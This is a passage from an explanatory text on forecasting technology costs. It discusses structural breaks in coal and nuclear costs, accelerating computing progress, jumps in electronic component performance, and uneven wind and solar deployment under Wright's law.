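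*The structure of technological learning* makes a similar distinction within a single technology. Factory-made parts such as battery packs tend to get cheaper everywhere at once, while the cost of procurement and installation depends on local workers, permits and competition. The non-equipment costs of rooftop solar, for instance, are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. Wright's law can apply to both kinds of cost, but the forecaster has to count world production for factory-made parts and local production for procurement and installation.

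### When the drift changes

A structural break is a lasting change in a technology's drift or volatility. The cost of building an American coal plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. Extending the earlier trend from 1970 would have predicted a 1987 cost of 65% of the 1970 level, less than a third of the actual cost. Even if the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.10, the actual cost would have been 2.4 standard deviations above the forecast.

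Pollution controls explain only part of the increase. McNerney and colleagues cite an estimate that sulphur scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Plants also got smaller and took longer to build, and construction productivity fell, but much of the increase remains unexplained.

The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely until Ford stopped making it, and the better cars that replaced it cost more. A plant that has to meet new pollution rules is likewise a different product from earlier plants.

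Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds a similar break in nuclear power, where costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. Koomey and colleagues doubt that the early period is relevant, arguing that falling costs for the first American reactors, which had capacities of tens of megawatts or a couple of hundred at most, are a poor guide to the costs of 1,000-megawatt plants. If they are right, the record covers two different products rather than one technology whose drift changed.

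When the drift changes, a forecast based on a long record adjusts slowly. If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, then s years after the shift the estimate reflects only s/m of it. Suppose that solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and 33 past changes, stopped getting cheaper. Five years later, the estimated drift would still be −0.085 on average, and the ten-year forecast would show the cost falling by 57% when it would not fall at all.

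Five years after the break, a five-year window would contain only data from after it, but its estimates are much noisier than the long window's. With solar's volatility of 0.15, the typical error in the estimated drift at that point would be 0.067 for the short window and 0.089 for the long one. Without a break, the errors would be 0.067 and 0.026. To choose the better window, the forecaster would therefore need to know whether a break had happened, which takes time to establish.

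Suppose the forecaster knows when the drift may have changed and compares the average change before and after that date. If the drift shifts by δ, the difference reaches two standard errors on average after

1/[(δ/2K)² − 1/m] years

The table applies this formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates, with m equal to the full length of each record.

| Technology | Drift µ | Volatility K | Years to detect that progress has stopped | Years to detect that it has halved |
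|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1 | 4 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 3 | 17 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 4 | 20 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 12 | never |

The last entry is "never" because the old solar drift has a standard error of 0.026, so a shift of 0.05 is less than two standard errors however long the new record gets. Solar's plateau in the 2000s lasted about seven years, too short to count as a break by this test. These detection times are optimistic because a forecaster usually doesn't know the date of a break and shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next. With θ = 0.63, detecting a complete stop in solar progress would take about 35 years instead of 12.

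In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors kept shrinking as the window grew to 16 yearly changes. This is good evidence against frequent large breaks, but it does not rule out smaller ones. If the drift changed eight years ago, a 16-year window still gives a better estimate on average than an 8-year window unless the change was larger than half of K. For solar modules, half of K is 0.075, or three-quarters of the drift. Drifts could therefore change quite often without making long windows worse. The sample also leaves out some of the worst reversals.

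### Faster than exponential

In computing, the long-run departure went the other way. Nagy and colleagues examined six measures of information technology in their 2011 study: storage, transmission and calculation, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century, with technologies such as punch cards and mechanical calculators. They kept only the points that set a new record, and fitted a curve that allows the growth rate to change:

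P(t) = [1 + λ(a + bt)]^(1/λ)

Here P is performance, and a and b are constants. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.693 times the absolute value of λ. All six estimates of λ were negative, and Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth in every case.

A small negative λ makes a large difference. If λ is −0.1 and performance now doubles every two years, then after 20 years the doubling time would be about 0.6 years and performance would have grown 135,000-fold, compared with 1,024-fold at a constant rate. After 29 years the doubling time would reach zero and performance would be infinite, which is physically impossible, so growth of this kind has to end before then.

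Two exponentials joined at a break also fitted the data better than one. A standard score that penalises extra parameters favoured this version for five of the six measures, but by too little to settle the matter. Progress may have accelerated gradually or switched to a faster rate at some point, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts. Nagy and colleagues expected the version with a break to forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once could change again. They also warned that all of their curves might fail to predict future performance, since they had tested only how well the curves fit past data. By several measures, chips have improved more slowly since the mid-2000s.

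In a random-walk model, accelerating improvement means that the drift grows over time. A forecast based on the full record since the nineteenth century would have underestimated the rate of improvement for most of the twentieth. Forecasts for coal plants after 1970 had the opposite error, predicting too much improvement.

### Progress in jumps

Progress can also be uneven from year to year even if its long-run rate is constant. In the design-complexity model, the total cost falls steadily when several equally slow components make up most of it, because their improvements average out. If one slow component dominates, the total barely moves for long periods and then drops sharply when that component improves.

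M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for jumps in performance in 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They studied 29 technical capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and tracked the level reached by the best 1% of each year's new products. They counted a year as an advance if that level rose by at least 26%. Of 63 runs of one or more consecutive years of advance, 49 (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

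These numbers are weaker evidence of jumps than they look. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in about 11% of the years. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of the runs would last one year, so independent shocks would also produce mostly short runs. The 79% figure is high partly because every period starts with a year chosen for its large gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that the timing of advances no longer differed significantly from a random order once they allowed the rate to change slowly over time.

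Jumps matter most for short forecasts. A capability that advances in 11% of years has a 31% chance of not advancing in a decade, but a 3% chance of not advancing in 30 years. A random walk with normally distributed shocks would therefore describe the 30-year total better than the next year's change.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the advances. One model used only the past record of each capability, and another added 20 indicators of the products on sale and the firms that made them. The second model ranked the years less accurately than the first in 15 of 19 test years. Advances that it gave a 30–40% probability happened 10% of the time. As with the combined cost laws, the extra variables made forecasts worse. The study covers only electronic components and measures performance, not cost.

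Production can grow just as unevenly, which affects forecasts from Wright's law. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, found that national wind and solar power do not follow smooth S-curves. After an erratic start, growth takes off, and the first acceleration ends when the technology supplies about 3% of a country's electricity. Its share then typically rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year, with pulses of faster and slower growth. If total electricity use stays the same, supply at that pace grows by 23% a year when the share is 3% and by 7% when it is 10%. A forecaster who extended the earlier growth rate would overestimate future experience and therefore the fall in cost. The error would be larger for installation, where experience is mostly local, than for modules, whose makers sell to many countries at different stages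 of growth.
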